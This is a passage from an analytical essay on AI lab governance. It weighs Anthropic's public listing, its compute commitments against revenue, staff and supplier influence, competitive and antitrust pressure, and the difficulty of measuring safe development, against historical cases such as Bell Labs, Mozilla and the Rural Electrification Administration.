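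Staff who are hard to replace can also push a lab towards its mission. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI because they doubted that it would develop AI safely, and they soon raised hundreds of millions of dollars to try to do so themselves. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who had helped lead OpenAI's safety work, resigned, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic. Altman acknowledged that OpenAI had more to do. But when researchers leave in protest, the staff who remain are on average less likely to object next time.

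Anthropic has sold its suppliers nonvoting shares. Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the buyers when it privately sold $26 billion of stock alongside its public offering, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). If the superstakeholder argument is right, withholding votes from these suppliers achieves little, because their influence comes from the chips and data centers Anthropic depends on.

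The public listing changes the pressure from staff in two ways. The Paypers expects it to create thousands of millionaires on paper among current and former employees. Once they can sell freely, they will no longer need one particular deal to go through, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. They will also see every day how a delayed product affects their share price. The founders' 50.1 percent of the votes prevents the hostile bid that Hart and Zingales feared, because a bidder who bought every public share would still lack a majority.

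### Thirteen years of revenue

Anthropic has promised to pay about $895 billion for computing capacity and infrastructure in the years ahead, according to News' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026). Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal roughly 13 years of revenue. The sums in the earlier cases were much smaller, even after adjusting for inflation.

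| Organization | Sum | What it was |
|---|---|---|
| Compartamos, 2000 | $6 million | What shareholders paid for their shares |
| Blue Cross of California, 1993 | $517 million | Sale of WellPoint shares |
| Mozilla, 2024 | $588 million | One year's spending |
| Bell Labs, early 1980s | $2 billion, or about $7 billion today | One year's budget |
| Rural Electrification Administration, 1935–1980 | $35.5 billion | All loans and guarantees |
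| Anthropic, November 2026 | $107 billion | Public and private share sales |

Anthropic's share sale, the largest in history, also differed from the one at Compartamos, where existing owners took all the proceeds. Anthropic's founders sold about 23 million shares, worth about $1.9 billion, while the company sold 956 million new ones. The new shares and the private sale together brought about $105 billion into the business. About $70 billion of the company's commitments fall due within 12 months, and at that rate the money would cover about a year and a half of them.

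Mozilla's reserves would cover 2.4 years of spending with no income, so it can refuse a bad offer. Anthropic, by contrast, has payments due over the next year that roughly equal a year's revenue at the third-quarter rate, so it depends on further growth, investors or both.

The 13-year figure overstates the burden if growth continues. Third-quarter revenue was 47 percent higher than the second quarter's, and by the end of October Anthropic was earning at a rate of $81 billion a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). At that rate, the commitments equal 11 years of revenue. If revenue reached four times the third-quarter rate, they would equal a little over three. The commitments make sense only for a company that expects to grow very fast, and a board that wanted to slow down for safety would have to explain to suppliers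 how it would pay them.

The rural power cooperatives took a similar risk when they built coal and nuclear plants for demand that never came. Anthropic has two advantages over them. It could probably resell unneeded computing capacity, though at a low price if the whole industry were slowing. Unlike Cajun Electric, it also has shareholders to absorb the first losses.

Anthropic depends less on any single customer than Mozilla does. Its five largest customers supplied about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and none supplied more than 10 percent, while Google accounts for at least 63 percent of Mozilla's revenue. No single customer can dictate to Anthropic, though Fortune pointed out that its customers can leave at any time. Anthropic is dependent on its suppliers instead.

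OpenAI earns less but has a similar appetite for capital. The Paypers reports that OpenAI told investors in the fall of 2026 that its revenue had reached a rate of $50 billion a year, and that it may list its shares as early as 2027. Fried suspects that OpenAI will ask the attorneys general to loosen the 2025 agreement if investors dislike the company's structure. This worry is reasonable because investors have refused to accept capped profits before.

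### Speed and rivals

Danish foundations have typically owned their companies for more than fifty years, and the REA gave farmers 35 years to repay, while Anthropic is five years old. Its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about 13 times what it had been a year earlier. SKS's loans grew about 2.65-fold a year, which was fast enough to hide how much its borrowers already owed.

Regulators work much more slowly. California took three years to settle what Blue Cross owed to charity, and the government's second case against AT&T lasted eight years before the company agreed to break up. A lab can grow very large during delays like these. In Musk's case against OpenAI, the jury found that he had known of the conduct he complained about as early as 2021, but he did not sue until 2024. By the verdict, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and even a judge who agreed with him on every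 point might have hesitated to break up a company of that size.

AT&T's managers could let Bardeen and Brattain study electrons for more than a year because no competitor could take the telephone network's customers. AI labs have no such protection. OpenAI told California's attorney general in 2025 that Google had committed to spending $75 billion on AI that year and that Meta planned to spend up to $65 billion. OpenAI has an interest in stressing its rivals' spending, but competition can pull an organization away from its mission, and competition from commercial insurers caused much of the drift at Blue Cross. A lab that spends three extra months testing a model may likewise lose customers to a rival that did not.

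Google's search profits can pay for DeepMind research that earns nothing for years, as AT&T's monopoly did for Bell Labs. But they protect DeepMind less than the monopoly protected Bell Labs, because Google has to defend them against chatbots, including ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. This gives Google a strong commercial reason to hurry its own lab. Unlike AT&T, Google also has no regulator setting its prices in return for a public service. AT&T's monopoly did not guarantee good conduct, as its suppression of the answering machine shows, but the company could not use the excuse that someone else would get there first.

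Dario Amodei promised on the day of the listing that Anthropic would take "as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and that it would not bend to business or political pressure. A lab that keeps such a promise alone bears the full burden of any delay. The labs could share that burden by slowing down together, but doing so is risky under competition law. In September 2026 the Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors. Even a weak claim gives a company's lawyers a reason to keep its executives out of talks about a joint slowdown.

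### How anyone would know

Researchers could at least count the farms with electricity or measure the size of a microlender's loans, but there is no agreed measure of whether a lab is developing AI safely.

If the OpenAI committee that can halt a release never does so, the company may have fixed every problem beforehand because it knew the committee was watching, or the committee may be too deferential to act. An outsider could not tell which from the record. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is very hard to judge how well these companies are governed because the law does not require them to publish much. The wording of a mission statement is an even poorer guide to governance. OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its mission statement during the restructuring, but Fried, a critic of its governance, thinks the change matters little because the attorneys general still require the Foundation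 to attend to safety.

The lack of a measure also makes it harder to apply the remedies that *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* considers. A lab could pay its staff in shares whose number depends on safety, so that an engineer who expected 1,000 shares after three years might get 1,200 if nothing went wrong and 600 after a serious accident. But whoever scored the results would control everyone's pay. The chapter warns against trusting the board with this, since the board might have drifted too, and suggests an outside referee such as Anthropic's trust. Three years is also too short to account for dangers that may appear much later, and few engineers would accept a job that made them wait twenty years for their shares.

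Another proposal would replace some shares with low-interest debt that turns into shares if the founders abandon the mission. A lab that borrowed $10 billion at 2 percent when the market rate was 6 percent would save $400 million a year. If it abandoned its mission, the new shares would shrink the stake of every existing shareholder, including staff. Someone would still have to decide when the lab had done so. According to the chapter, a more basic obstacle is that few investors would lend on such terms. The $10 billion would also cover less than two months of what Anthropic owes over the next year.

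Companies must disclose more when they list their shares. Bracy's coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, to make OpenAI explain before it lists how its nonprofit's control could hurt shareholders. Anthropic has already warned investors that it may delay or abandon profitable opportunities for its public purpose. Investors can use these disclosures to judge what the mission might cost them, but the disclosures would be more useful to everyone else if the labs also had to report each time they put the mission ahead of profit.
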